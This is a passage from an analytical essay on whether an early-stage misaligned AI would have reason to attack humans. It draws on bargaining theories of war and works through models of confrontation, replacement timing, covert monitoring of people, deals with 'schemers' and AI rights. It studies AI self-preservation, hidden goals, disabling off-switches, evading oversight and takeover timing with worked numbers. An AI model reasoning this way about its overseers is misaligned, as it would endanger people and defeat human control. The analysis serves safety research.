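The companies also acted separately, each on its own models. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for the industry to coordinate on the pace of progress, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to "pace the frontier" (ANI, September 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*). A few days later Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that the industry as a whole had no need to slow down, according to ETV Bharat (September 2026, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over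 Safety Concerns*). Governments have taken at least one step that could help spread a warning. The United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents (Axios, September 2026, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*).

The pauses are therefore good evidence for the first two human powers and much weaker evidence for the third. A developer's pause stops an AI that is still inside the developer's systems. An AI that had copied itself elsewhere would be in less danger until other companies and governments also acted to stop it.

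### Building a rival

People could also build a rival AI. Soares argues in his post that people who have just built one superintelligence could build another if nothing stops them. They might stand no chance against the first one themselves, but "the next superintelligence humanity builds could in principle be a problem". He thinks this is reason enough for an AI indifferent to humans to kill them, even without his opening argument that it would do so for the energy in living things, or by using up the sun. He and Yudkowsky repeat the argument about a rival AI in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

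A rival AI could be a problem for the first even if it didn't win. If the two fought, the first would have to spend resources on the war. If they made peace, the rival would want a share of the resources. Some of Soares's commenters expect powerful AIs to make deals with one another and leave humans out. One compares this to the colonial powers, which fought each other constantly while they conquered everyone else. If these commenters are right, a rival might do nothing to protect humans, but its arrival would still leave the first AI worse off, so the first AI would have a reason to prevent it.

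Another commenter objects that a superintelligence would be far better than humans at building the next one. It would therefore have more to fear from its own successors, whose goals might differ from its own, than from anything people could make without the help of other AIs. On this view, Soares's argument applies only during the transition, before any AI is fully dominant. Someone replies that an AI can have both problems at once. That is true, but the threat from humans may be too small to matter. If the first AI is years ahead and still improving, a human project starting from nothing is unlikely to catch up.

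This objection doesn't weaken the claim about early-stage AIs, because that claim is about the transition. At that stage, humans may not have to build a rival AI from scratch. Several companies train advanced models at the same time, and one of them could be a few months from finishing a rival when the first AI starts planning. People might even build the rival specifically to help them find and contain the first AI.

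### Guarding eight billion people

An AI that feared a rival could monitor people to make sure they never built one. Soares says in a footnote that killing everyone sounds much easier. The people being monitored would be trying to evade the system, and he asks why an AI would leave "clever antagonists" at its rear.

A commenter disputes the footnote on how much this would take, arguing that several superintelligent AI guards for every human would not need much energy compared with keeping the humans alive, and would need far less than a trillionth of what the AI would have. The arithmetic supports this, at least for an AI that controls the solar system. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people use about 800 billion watts. The sun gives off nearly 500 trillion times as much. If guarding people took as much energy as keeping them alive, it would use about one part in 500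 trillion of the sun's output.

An early-stage AI has no such energy supply. The world's power stations produce about 3.5 trillion watts on average, so guarding every human at 100 watts each would take nearly a quarter of all electricity, and the AI could hardly divert that much in secret. But it wouldn't need to watch everyone. Few people can help to build an advanced AI, and they need special chips and large data centres. If there were 100,000 such people, which is only a guess, guarding them would take 10 megawatts, and a single data centre can supply that.

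The main obstacle for an early-stage AI is therefore guarding people without being noticed, rather than finding the energy to do it. A dominant AI can guard people openly, because it doesn't matter if they object. An early-stage AI has to guard people who could still switch it off if they noticed, and some of them are among the best in the world at noticing. Soares's footnote is weak when applied, as he does, to a superintelligence that has already won, but it is stronger for an AI that hasn't. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who disagrees with much of the post, draws a similar line in his comment on it. He thinks killing most humans might be the easiest way for a weak AI to prevail in a conflict, because it may have no other way to be sure that they aren't a threat, whereas a very powerful AI could make itself safe from humans using a negligible share of its resources.

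Even a weak AI might have an option between guarding people and killing them. Another commenter suggests that it would be easier to destroy humanity's technology, since eight billion people without it wouldn't build a rival superintelligence any time soon. The commenter adds that this might be just as bad for most people, who depend on global supply chains to stay alive. Their deaths would be a by-product by the test of whether the plan would still work if the victims survived, because the AI would only need the technology gone. But it would have attacked the technology because of what humans could do with it, and the resulting hunger would mainly affect humans.

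## When would it pay such an AI to strike first?

War is puzzling because fighting destroys things that both sides want, so both would have done better to agree beforehand on whatever settlement they end up with. The political scientist James Fearon (1995) concluded in *Rationalist explanations for war* that what a country stood to gain by fighting isn't enough to explain a war, and that one also has to explain why it couldn't make a deal both sides preferred. An early-stage AI may have good reason to fear humans, but attacking them would be risky and damaging for the AI too. Anyone who expects it to attack therefore also has to explain why it couldn't make such a deal with humans.

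Fearon imagines two people dividing $100. They can agree on a split, or each can pay $20 to fight, with an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. Such deals exist even when one side is weak. If the first person has only a 30% chance of winning, fighting is worth $10 to him and $50 to his opponent, and both should prefer any deal that gives him between $10 and $50. An early-stage AI might be in the first person's position, where even a small share is better than a fight it will probably lose.

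Fearon finds two main reasons rational parties can miss such a deal. They may misjudge each other, because each side knows things the other doesn't and has a reason to mislead. Or they may face a commitment problem, where both would gain from an agreement but neither can trust the other to keep it. A later article, *War Is in the Error Term*, argues that these conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient. So finding them between humans and an AI would show only that war was possible.

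### Hidden strength

If each of the two people is certain of winning, each values the fight at $80, and no split of $100 can satisfy both. According to Fearon, something like this happened before the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost sure they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan even odds if it attacked immediately. The Japanese had much better intelligence, but they couldn't correct the Russians' mistake. The Russians would have had no reason to believe a boast, and explaining the Japanese plans in detail would have helped Russia defeat Japan.

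The philosopher Simon Goldstein (2025), in *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, applies this theory to AIs that have roughly human capabilities and goals that conflict with ours. He leaves out much stronger AIs because they would have no more reason to bargain with us than we have to bargain with ants. Among the AIs he considers, he expects misjudgements to be unusually common. Nobody knows how to estimate an AI's chance of winning a war from its test scores. The weapons would be new, the two sides would have no earlier war to learn from, and even an AI's developers have little insight into how it would pursue its goals. Many people might also assume that AIs will always be docile, and so not see them as something to bargain with.

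Most of these points show that the outcome would be hard to predict, not that the two sides would disagree about it. Two people can both be very unsure about a horse race and still accept the same odds. Goldstein replies that AIs and humans may analyse evidence differently. That is plausible, but by Fearon's strict standard it would be a failure of reasoning, since fully rational parties with the same evidence should reach the same estimate.

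Concealment seems a more serious problem. An early-stage AI may know much more about its own abilities and plans than humans do, and it can't safely disclose this. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) considers a case in which humans would halt a highly capable AI if they knew how capable it was. Such an AI can't demonstrate its strength to get a better deal, because humans would then shut it down. Unlike the Japanese, who could send diplomats, it also can't easily open negotiations, since it would first have to admit that it had aims of its own.

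### Promises that nobody can enforce

Two sides that understand each other perfectly can still fight if one is getting stronger. Suppose humans and an AI have $100 to divide this year and another $100 next year. Whoever wins a war this year takes both sums, and a war costs each side $20. Humans have a 70% chance of winning this year, so fighting now is worth 0.7 × $200 − $20 = $120 to them. Next year their chance will be only 20%. Fighting over the second $100 would then be worth 0.2 × $100 − $20 = $0 to them, so the AI could keep the whole sum without provoking a war. The most the AI can offer them this year is the first $100, which is less than $120, so they attack.

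A better deal would give humans $130 over the two years and leave the AI $70, whereas fighting now is worth only $40 to it. But the AI would have to hand over $30 next year, when nobody could make it pay.

Wars of this kind are preventive. Fearon points out that the weakening side fights because it fears the peace it would have to accept once the other side is stronger, even if it doesn't expect anyone to attack it later.

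Goldstein's case is most convincing on sudden shifts in power. AIs improve as developers use more data and computing power, sometimes gain new abilities suddenly, and increasingly help to build better AIs. He notes that countries can sometimes adjust to a gradual shift in power by bargaining repeatedly, but a sudden jump leaves no time for that. He compares humans' position to Israel's in 1981, when it bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor rather than wait for Iraq to have nuclear weapons.

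Some bargains would shift power from one side to the other. An AI that agrees to keep an off-switch becomes weaker and has to rely on people's promises not to use it, while people who agree to remove the switch may never get it back. Finland faced a similar choice in 1939, when Stalin demanded some tiny islands that he seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they believed he would use the islands to press them for more, and the two countries went to war. An AI and its developers could likewise fail to agree about a switch even if both would prefer some compromise to a fight.

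*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* concludes that a way to enforce promises is most likely to work if people set it up while they still have leverage over the AI. But it would have to bind an AI that might later outwit whoever enforces it. Goldstein's suggestions include limiting the growth of AI capabilities and, in work with Peter Salib, giving AIs property and contract rights.

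### How far a war would go

A war between humans and an AI need not kill most people. The AI might fight only for a better position in later talks, as many countries have done. It would be more likely to stop there if the two sides shared some idea of where to stop.

Countries at war often observe limits that nobody negotiated, such as a coastline, a ban on gas, or the distinction between soldiers and civilians. Each side can see the limit and expects the other to see it too. Each also has something to lose if the limit breaks down, because a country that bombs its enemy's cities risks having its own bombed. Goldstein thinks humans and AIs would lack such limits. An AI may have no cities or civilians for people to spare in return, and biological weapons might not harm it. The computers it runs on may be in human cities, so people might not be able to attack them without killing other people.

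He illustrates the problem with a small game. If both sides fight a limited war, each gets 0.4. If both fight without limits, each gets 0.1. If only one side holds back, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. Both do best if both hold back, but with these numbers a side should hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. Countries with a long history of fighting each other may reach that level of confidence, but humans and AIs would have no such history.

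This argument is directly relevant to whether an AI's fear of humans would lead to mass death, because it concerns how a limited conflict could become an unlimited one. It is also fairly speculative. An AI that depended on particular data centres would have something like territory, and people could offer to spare those data centres if the AI spared their cities. A war could also end before either side had to think about limits, if people managed to switch the AI off in the first hour.

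### Fear on both sides

In *Causes of War*, the economists Baliga and Sjöström (2024) distinguish preventive war from pre-emptive war, in which one side attacks because it expects an attack at any moment. Humans have a preventive motive to stop an AI that is getting stronger. In the model from *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, humans halt the AI when its later independence and bargaining power would be greatest. An AI that expects to be halted has a pre-emptive motive, because it must act before humans do.

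An individual AI can also have a preventive motive. AIs as a group are getting stronger, but any one model falls behind when its developers release the next. An AI whose successor will have different goals may therefore see itself as a declining power, although Goldstein treats AI as a rising one.

Striking first would also be a large advantage. Fearon compares the problem to that of two gunslingers in a town without a sheriff. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would prefer peace to a gunfight. Since neither can trust the other not to shoot, they may not get peace. In Fearon's model, no peaceful division is stable if striking first, rather than being struck first, raises a side's chance of winning by more than the combined harm that fighting would do to both sides, measured as a share of what is at stake. Suppose an AI would have a 30% chance of winning if it attacked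 by surprise and no chance if humans switched it off first. Peace could then hold only if the combined harm from fighting would equal at least 30% of what is at stake.

Fearon doubts that this kind of fear often starts a war by itself. In July 1914, European leaders thought striking first was a huge advantage, but they had been at peace for years with the same weapons. He thinks such fears mostly make other causes of war worse. This is less reassuring in the case of AI, because people have had no long period of peace with AIs of the kind they would be facing.

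Baliga and Sjöström show how fear can spread even if almost everyone wants peace. If each side thinks there is a small chance that the other is determined to attack, those who would lose least by attacking do so as a precaution. That makes an attack more likely, so those who are slightly more reluctant attack too, and in some cases everyone does. People have this kind of doubt about AIs, because they can't reliably tell which ones are misaligned. They might shut down an AI that would never have harmed them, and an AI that would otherwise have left them alone might attack because it expects to be shut down.

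### The confrontation question

Denis Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, tries to work out exactly when an AI would do better by seizing control. His AI gets a reward of 1 at every step while it is running. If it cooperates, there is a chance *s* at each step that humans shut it down for good. If it confronts them, it pays a one-time cost *C*, gives up that step's reward, and then runs forever. A discount factor, γ, measures its patience. With γ = 0.99, a reward is worth 1% less for each step the AI has to wait for it. The two choices have these values:

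- No confrontation: 1 / (1 − γ(1 − *s*))
- Confrontation: γ / (1 − γ) − *C*

Saklakov calls the value of confrontation minus the value of cooperation the confrontation incentive, Δ. For a patient AI with γ = 0.99 and a 1% chance of shutdown at each step, cooperation is worth about 50 and confrontation is worth 99 − *C*, where *C* is the loss from confrontation. The AI therefore gains by confronting humans if *C* is below about 49 steps' reward. For an AI with γ = 0.9 and a 10% chance of shutdown, that limit is less than 4 steps' reward. With γ = 0.5 and a 50% chance of shutdown, the AI wouldn't confront humans even if *C* were zero, because it cares too little about the future.

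These calculations are correct, but they don't support Saklakov's broader claim, which draws on the theorems on power-seeking, that almost any misaligned AI gains by confrontation unless it has a perverse preference for shutdown. His own examples contradict this claim. The impatient AI would do better to cooperate even though it has no wish to shut down, and so would a patient one facing a cost of 50.

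He also assumes that confrontation always succeeds, which is a poor description of an early-stage AI. If failure means shutdown and the attempt has no other downside, the AI with γ = 0.99 needs about a 51% chance of success before trying is better than waiting. With γ = 0.999, a more patient AI needs only a 9% chance. Very patient AIs might therefore act on a small chance of success, at least in a model where the only alternative is to wait for a shutdown that will eventually come.

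Saklakov then adds the choice humans face. They can trust the AI or try to shut it down first, and the AI can cooperate or fight.

| | AI cooperates | AI fights |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans trust** | Humans: high. AI: high. | Humans: very low. AI: value of confrontation. |
| **Humans pre-empt** | Humans: moderate. AI: 0. | Humans: low. AI: low. |

From this table he concludes that stable peace is possible if Δ is negative, but not if it is zero or more. His proof is informal, and some of it fails. When Δ is exactly zero, the AI gains nothing by switching from cooperation to fighting, so peace is still an equilibrium, though a fragile one. Saklakov also calls pre-emption the humans' dominant strategy when Δ isn't negative, meaning that it is their best choice whatever the AI does. But in the table, they do better to trust an AI that is going to cooperate.

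Even when Δ is positive, open conflict is a stable outcome only if the AI does at least as well by fighting a losing battle as by letting humans switch it off. If it does worse, no pair of fixed choices is stable, and each side has a reason to be unpredictable. Humans do better to pre-empt an AI that will fight and to trust one that won't, while the AI does better to fight humans who trust it and to give in to those who don't.

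When Δ is negative, the AI would rather cooperate with humans who trust it, and they would rather trust it if it cooperates. But if the AI would also rather fight and lose than be switched off without resisting, there is a second equilibrium in which both sides attack because each expects the other to. This case may be the most interesting one for the claim about early-stage AIs, because an AI could attack humans who distrust it even if it had nothing to gain by turning on humans who trusted it.

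In Saklakov's model, "confrontation" includes evading oversight or disabling an off-switch as well as using force, so an AI that chose confrontation would not necessarily kill anyone.

### Attack now or wait a year?

Saklakov's AI has no reason to delay, because its chance of success never changes. An AI that expects to get stronger has a harder choice. Suppose, using invented numbers, that winning is worth 100 to the AI and shutdown or replacement is worth 0. If it attacks now, it has a 0.3 chance of success, so attacking now is worth 30. If it waits a year, its chance will be 0.8, provided that nobody has replaced it by then.

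If the chance of replacement during the year is 0.4, waiting is worth 0.6 × 0.8 × 100 = 48, and the AI waits. If the chance is 0.7, waiting is worth only 0.3 × 0.8 × 100 = 24, and it attacks now. The two choices are equally good when the chance of replacement is 1 − 0.3/0.8 = 0.625, or about 8% each month. The value of winning doesn't affect this threshold because it multiplies both sides, so the AI's choice depends on how fast it is getting stronger and how likely it is to be replaced.

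A misaligned AI may attack sooner if it expects to be replaced. This is a problem for people who want to stay safe by replacing AIs often, before a misaligned one becomes powerful. Developers who release a new model every few months might already be past the threshold.

However, an attempt at a 0.3 chance of success usually fails. Here is what happens in the example at three different chances of replacement:

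| Chance of replacement | AI's choice | Chance of an attempt | Chance it succeeds | Chance it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Wait | 60% | 48% | 12% |
| 0.6 | Wait | 40% | 32% | 8% |
| 0.7 | Attack now | 100% | 30% | 70% |

As replacement becomes more frequent, the chance of a successful takeover here falls to 30% and then stays there. But the chance of a failed attack jumps from under 8% to 70% once the frequency passes the threshold. Whether people should accept this tradeoff depends on how much harm a failed attack does and what they learn from it. A failed attack that does little damage and alerts everyone to the danger could greatly benefit them, but if it kills ten million people, a slightly lower chance of takeover may not seem worth it.

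People would also have to act on the warning. If they learned nothing and two more AIs each made an attempt with the same 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one of the three succeeded would be 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%.

The example gives replacement and failure the same value, but an AI might value them differently. If its successor would carry on part of its work, quiet replacement might be worth 40 to it. A failed attack might still be worth 0, because alarmed developers would make sure that no later model shared its goal. Waiting is then worth at least 40 however likely replacement is, and attacking now is worth only 30, so the AI always waits.

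A commenter on the post *Making deals with early schemers* suggests changing the training data from one generation of AIs to the next, so that misaligned AIs in different generations are less likely to share goals. That could make an AI more willing to cooperate with humans, since it could no longer count on its successors to pursue its goals. But it also makes being replaced worse for the AI, so if people have nothing better to offer, an AI that would have waited might attack instead.

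### Several AIs and a divided humanity

The scenario so far has been one AI against all of humanity. Goldstein argues that AIs could fight a war without having a government, whether as copies of one model, as a group that had agreed to cooperate, or as loosely organised guerrillas within a human country.

Goldstein is right that AIs need little unity to fight a war, but they need more for a well-timed first strike, because an AI that attacks while the others hold back only gives people a warning. He repeats an example from the game theorist Thomas Schelling, in which a man with six bullets holds off a mob of twenty that can't coordinate. AIs with different goals might hesitate in the same way, and some might do better by informing on the others.

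Rivalry between AIs could also lead one of them to attack sooner. In the example above, an AI that faces a 0.4 chance of replacement waits. Suppose there is also an independent 0.4 chance that a rival AI will permanently overtake it during the year. Its chance of still being able to attack falls to 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and waiting is worth 0.36 × 80 = 28.8. Attacking now is worth slightly more, at 30, so the AI attacks now.

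Humans are even less united. Baliga and Sjöström say their survey simplifies by treating each side as a single unit, and Saklakov leaves groups of humans with different interests to future work. One group might want to shut an AI down while another wanted to keep it running for profit or military advantage. That would make shutdown less likely and give the AI a reason to wait. But division might also make people easier to defeat now. If it raised the AI's current chance of success from 0.3 to 0.5 and left the later chance at 0.8, the threshold would fall from 0.625 to 0.375.

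Governments may also be more afraid of one another than of any AI. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a state that is about to gain a decisive advantage from powerful AI and wants to convince a rival that it won't abuse that advantage, so that the rival doesn't attack first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares the race to build such AI with a nuclear standoff. Two nuclear powers that can both retaliate are safe as long as both wait. In the paper's model of the AI race, a competitor that waits doesn't lower the risk of catastrophe, and it loses everything if the other side builds an AI that does what its makers want. Governments that think this way may keep developing an AI they are afraid of. They will also find it hard to make the AI a promise on behalf of humanity, because none of them controls the others.

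### Patience and gambling

A takeover that took years to bring any benefit would appeal only to an AI whose goal reached at least that far ahead. But impatience doesn't always make an AI safer. If the AI in the example values a victory next year half as much as a victory now, then waiting is worth 24 instead of 48 even when the chance of replacement is only 0.4, so it attacks now. An impatient AI has less reason to want power, but if force would quickly get it what it wants, it also has less reason to wait until it is strong.

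The example also assumes that the AI is indifferent between 30 for certain and a 30% chance of 100. Many people would take the 30, and Fearon assumes that national leaders don't like gambling with their country's survival either. An AI might be just as cautious if a small share of the world's resources gave it most of what it wanted.

Other goals would make the AI reckless. Suppose one of the two people dividing $100 needs $80 by tonight to pay a violent creditor, and any smaller sum is useless to him. If he fights and wins, he has exactly $80 left after the cost of fighting, so he would rather fight with an even chance of winning than accept $69. His opponent won't offer him $80, because that would leave her with $20 and she values the fight at $30. They would both do better to toss a coin for the whole $100 and save the cost of fighting, but only if each could trust the other to accept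 the result. Like the man in debt, an AI whose goal was worth almost nothing to it unless it controlled nearly everything might attack even when it expected to lose.

A commenter on the post *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* argues that an AI that can make use of a smaller share can lose more than it gains from a violent takeover, even an easy one. The commenter adds that as takeover gets easier, the AI also has less to gain from it compared with a compromise. The $100 example supports this. Someone with a 95% chance of winning can demand at least $75 without a fight, and his opponent should give him even more. Someone with a 30% chance can hold out for only $10. An early-stage AI would thus have to settle for much less than a stronger one, and to ask even for that, it would have to reveal itself to people who could still switch it off.

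## Would dependence on humans, or a deal with them, remove the motive?

An early-stage AI that killed everyone might not survive long afterwards, because people run the power stations that supply its electricity, make its chips and replace its broken parts. The examples so far leave this out, since in them an AI that defeats humans gets everything it wanted. The AI doesn't need other species for this work. Its dependence on humans is probably the best reason to doubt that it would kill people while they could still stop it.

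### What the AI would have to do for itself

To do without people, an AI would have to run power stations and the industries that supply them. A power station needs spare parts, somebody has to mine the metal for them, and the mine needs machines with parts of their own. Making chips would be harder still, because chip factories rely on extremely complicated equipment from many specialised suppliers. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* names two developments that would end an AI's dependence: AI that can do all the work people do, and robots that can run the whole supply chain for computing without people. The paper gives no date for either, but the timing probably depends more on robots than on intelligence, since an AI that can prove theorems may still have no way to replace a worn bearing.

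An AI that attacked before it could do without people could still survive if it lasted long enough to build whatever was missing. Suppose it had its own power supply and a tenth of its chips failed each year. Half of them would still work after about six and a half years. In that time it would need to complete its own supply chain, which is easier than replacing the whole economy because much of the economy makes things that only people want. But a single gap, such as a chemical that nobody was left to make, could eventually stop everything. An AI that could wait would do better to find such gaps while there were still people to fill them.

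An AI that needs people's work would be making a mistake if it killed them, but it would still have a reason to control them. The people it needs are also among those it has most reason to fear, since anyone who can keep a power station running can also shut it down. In Critch and Tsimerman's story about the social media company, the AIs rule the survivors of the war until robots can run the economy.

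The AI also doesn't need all eight billion of us. Its dependence would protect workers in the chip and power industries, and the farmers, doctors and teachers those workers depend on. This group is very large, but it may not include everyone.

### Monkeys, wolves and mitochondria

Some unequal species get along well. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves roam close to their young, and the wolves leave the young alone even though they would be easy prey. The usual explanation is that the wolves keep other predators away while the monkeys help the wolves find rodents. People also tolerate some animals that can hurt them. Swimmers avoid jellyfish and don't try to exterminate them, because avoiding them is less trouble. An optimist could add that greater intelligence would make it easier for an AI to cooperate with people or avoid them, not just to kill them, so we can't assume that a smarter AI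 would be more violent.

These examples show that a dangerous animal can have good reasons to hold back. They are a poor guide to how often it does, because we can't observe the partnerships that ended when one species wiped out the other. Unlike wolves or jellyfish, an AI might also become much more capable every few months, and it might be able to track people to their homes and cut off their electricity.

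Mitochondria supply most complex cells with energy, but they are a weaker example of a lasting partnership between unequals than they seem. Most of their genes have moved to the host cell's nucleus, which gave the host control over them. The mutualism paper notes that the single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondrion altogether after it acquired a pathway that made the mitochondrion unnecessary.

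### How much would an AI pay for human help?

The paper models how long an AI that cares nothing for humans would still find it worthwhile to treat them well. Humans and the AI divide one unit of resources. The relationship counts as mutualism only if both do better than they would without each other, which for humans means better than before AI existed. The AI makes resources more productive in human hands. If they become five times as productive, humans need only a fifth of them to do as well as before.

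The AI's independence, θ, is the fraction of its full productivity that it would keep without human help. Human cooperation adds the rest, so the AI will give humans at most a share of 1 − θ. If it could manage 70% alone, it would give up to 30%, which is more than the fifth that humans need. If it could manage 90% alone, it would give no more than 10%, and humans would end up worse off than before AI. Both sides can gain only if

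θ < 1 − max(*x*ₕ, *x̄*),

where *x*ₕ is the share that makes humans as well off as before AI, and *x̄* is the share that keeps human labour and institutions going. The AI's capability doesn't appear in this condition. A brilliant AI that still needed miners would have to pay them, while a mediocre one with robot miners would not.

Even an AI that depends on humans completely might not treat them well. Suppose a tenth of the resources is enough to keep people working, and a breakdown in relations would leave them with half the welfare they had before AI. If the AI has all the bargaining power, it offers them a tenth. By the model's measure, this leaves them with about 62% of their earlier welfare, and they accept because refusing would leave them with 50%.

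Workers do even worse if the AI can easily replace them with other workers. If several groups can supply the same thing, they undercut one another until each gets only what it would have had without a deal. A small group that controlled the supply of chips could therefore prosper while most people became poorer.

Humans also have some leverage if they can do damage. If a conflict would destroy a fraction γ of the AI's maximum output, the most it would give them rises to 1 − θ + γ. Even an AI that needed nothing from people would leave them their fifth if they could otherwise destroy more than a fifth of what it could produce. The paper therefore recommends that humans preserve their ability to do such damage. This seems sensible, but that ability also gives an early-stage AI a reason to disarm them.

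The prediction that mutualism will end depends on assumptions including that AIs become more independent as they become more capable, and that the damage humans can do shrinks relative to what the AI can produce. If AIs kept needing people for new tasks, the dependence might never end. The paper also claims that an AI which no longer needed humans would have to care about them almost perfectly to keep them as well off as before. That holds only if its goal is insatiable, so that extra resources never lose their value to it. An AI with a more modest goal might leave people what they have. The end of mutualism also need not mean extinction, because people could be worse off than before AI and still be alive.

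### Attack or ignore

If dependence only postpones the problem, people might use the time to reach an agreement with the AI. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that current law makes agreement harder by treating an AI as its owner's property. A company can earn more from an AI whose goals overlap 80% with its own than from one whose goals overlap 40%, so it has a reason to replace or reprogram the second AI. The AI can't avoid this conflict by pursuing its own goal in its spare time, because the company owns all its time.

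A dispute with one company could turn an AI against people in general, because the police and the government will probably help the company if the AI resists. The company benefits from shutting the AI down, but the danger of retaliation falls on everyone the AI expects to intervene, "possibly all of humanity".

Salib and Goldstein represent the situation as a game in which each side can attack or ignore the other:

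| | AI attacks | AI ignores |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | Humans: 1,000. AI: 1,000. | Humans: 5,000. AI: 0. |
| **Humans ignore** | Humans: 0. AI: 5,000. | Humans: 3,000. AI: 3,000. |

The order of the payoffs matters, not their exact size. A successful attacker gains the resources that the other side would have used, but fighting destroys some of them, and more when both sides attack. Attacking is also better than being attacked. If the AI ignores humans, they can raise their payoff from 3,000 to 5,000 by attacking it, and if it attacks, they can raise theirs from 0 to 1,000 by attacking back. The AI faces the same choice. So both attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if neither had attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

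In this game, humans can "attack" by switching the AI off, retraining it or taking total control of it. The AI can attack by any means that stops humans from pursuing their goals, so it need not kill anyone. But Salib and Goldstein expect each side to aim for permanent victory, because an AI that killed one chief executive to avoid shutdown, for instance, would then face a much larger group of angry people.

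They acknowledge that other games might fit the situation, including one in which each side prefers peace as long as the other keeps it. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape. That difficulty makes it a good test of a remedy but doesn't show that humans and AIs are in a prisoner's dilemma. The equal payoffs also suit two sides of similar strength better than they suit humans and an early-stage AI, because the AI would probably lose an open war. If a war left the AI with nothing, it would gain nothing by fighting back.

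The AI's dependence on humans would not alone remove its motive to attack. Suppose the AI needs people so badly that defeating peaceful humans is worth only 2,500 to it. It would then rather leave them in peace. But the humans' payoffs haven't changed, so they still do better by attacking, and if the AI expects that, it attacks too. To avoid this, humans must also have something to lose by switching the AI off. They might if their economy depended on it, but then they would also find it hard to switch it off when they needed to.

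### Contracts instead of a peace treaty

Salib and Goldstein think the threat of punishment wouldn't help, because an AI that already expects to be deleted can't be made much worse off. They also doubt that a right not to be switched off would be enough. It would benefit the AI only at humans' expense, and humans couldn't credibly promise to respect it as the AI became more capable. The two sides could sign a peace treaty, but if one broke it by destroying the other, the victim couldn't sue for the breach.

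They propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who wrong them, as corporations already can. People might give an AI computing power for its own projects in return for a cure for a cancer. Courts could enforce a bargain of that size, and both sides would gain from it. After many such bargains, each side would lose a lot of future trade by attacking. A court could also take an AI's property, so the threat of a fine might start to deter it.

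Suppose trade adds 3,000 to what each side gets from peace, for a total of 6,000. That is more than the 5,000 a side would get by attacking a peaceful partner. But a side that expects to be attacked still does better to attack, because it gets 1,000 instead of nothing. Each side should therefore keep the peace only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do so. If trade adds 11,000, that threshold falls to 10%. So if trade is valuable enough to both sides, peace can be the better choice even when they distrust each other.

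Salib and Goldstein expect humans to have something valuable to sell for longer than many people think. One reason they give is comparative advantage, but that guarantees people only some pay, which may not be enough to live on. If $2 worth of computing could do a day of human work, no AI would pay a person more than $2 a day. The economics writer Noah Smith thinks there may be plenty of well-paid jobs even after AI surpasses people at every task. But *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* reports that he makes an exception for the case where energy can be turned into more computing, because it could then be more profitable to starve humans and make more AI.

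An AI could also spend its earnings on robots and power plants. Trade would then give it a reason to keep the peace now while helping it do without people later. Salib and Goldstein consider the worry that rights would make AIs more powerful and so more dangerous. They reply that where rights make a difference, the effect should be good on average. Their reply is more convincing for an AI that would have become independent anyway than for one that could do so only with the money.

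### Would an AI believe the offer?

People could also offer a deal to a particular AI without waiting for new laws. The post *Making deals with early schemers* discusses this idea, using "schemer" to mean an AI that hides its misaligned goals. People might promise such an AI resources if it admits what it wants and helps them with safety research.

Suppose the AI gives itself a 30% chance of taking over and sees no value in a failed attempt. If it thinks people are 60% likely to keep their promise, they must offer it something worth at least half as much to it as a takeover, since 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. If it thinks the chance is only 25%, even an offer worth as much as a takeover isn't enough. People would have to give up the least to an AI that would be mostly satisfied with a small share of the world's resources.

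The AI would also have trouble telling whether the offer was real. Its developers control much of what it sees, and they sometimes test AIs with invented situations. An offer of payment for a confession looks a lot like such a test. Fake offers might catch some misaligned AIs, but they would make real offers harder for later AIs to believe. People would have trouble trusting the confession, since a well-behaved AI could pretend to be misaligned in order to be paid.

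Paying part of the price in advance would help, and so would a law that bound a company's future managers. Salib and Goldstein point out that changing the law takes time and effort, which would give an AI some protection if humans suddenly changed their minds. But humans would still write the law and run the courts, so an AI could not be sure they would keep enforcing its contracts if they became seriously afraid of it.

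Refusing to bargain also gives an AI with different values a reason to hide them. In *Against Coercion* (2026), the philosopher Maria Sekatskaya compares the present approach to telling an intelligent being to accept your values or be destroyed. She proposes replacing one-sided control with a social contract between humans and AIs. She is right that a threat by itself encourages concealment, but a contract would not entirely remove this problem. People would presumably refuse to accept some goals, and an AI with one of those goals would still do best to hide it.

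### Rights and the off-switch

Several well-known people, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the historian Yuval Noah Harari, oppose rights for AIs because they fear this would make it harder to switch off a dangerous one. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, reply that AI rights are compatible with an off-switch, at least under American law. A government can dissolve a corporation, so switching off an AI that had only the rights of a corporation would raise no new legal problem. This should reassure the AI less than it reassures people who want an off-switch, because the AI's property would belong to a legal person that the state could abolish.

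The harder case is an AI that the law recognises as a person in its own right, like a human being. Alexander and Simon suppose that such an AI would have a right to continued existence. They argue that deleting it would violate this right, but suspending it would not, as long as people saved its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and its current state. Suspension would restrict only its liberty, as quarantine restricts a patient's. In their scheme, a specialised AI without rights of its own would detect signs of danger and suspend the AI. A board of humans and AIs would then review the case, and an agent would represent the suspended AI. Further reviews would have to follow at regular intervals, because a suspension that never ended would amount to deletion.

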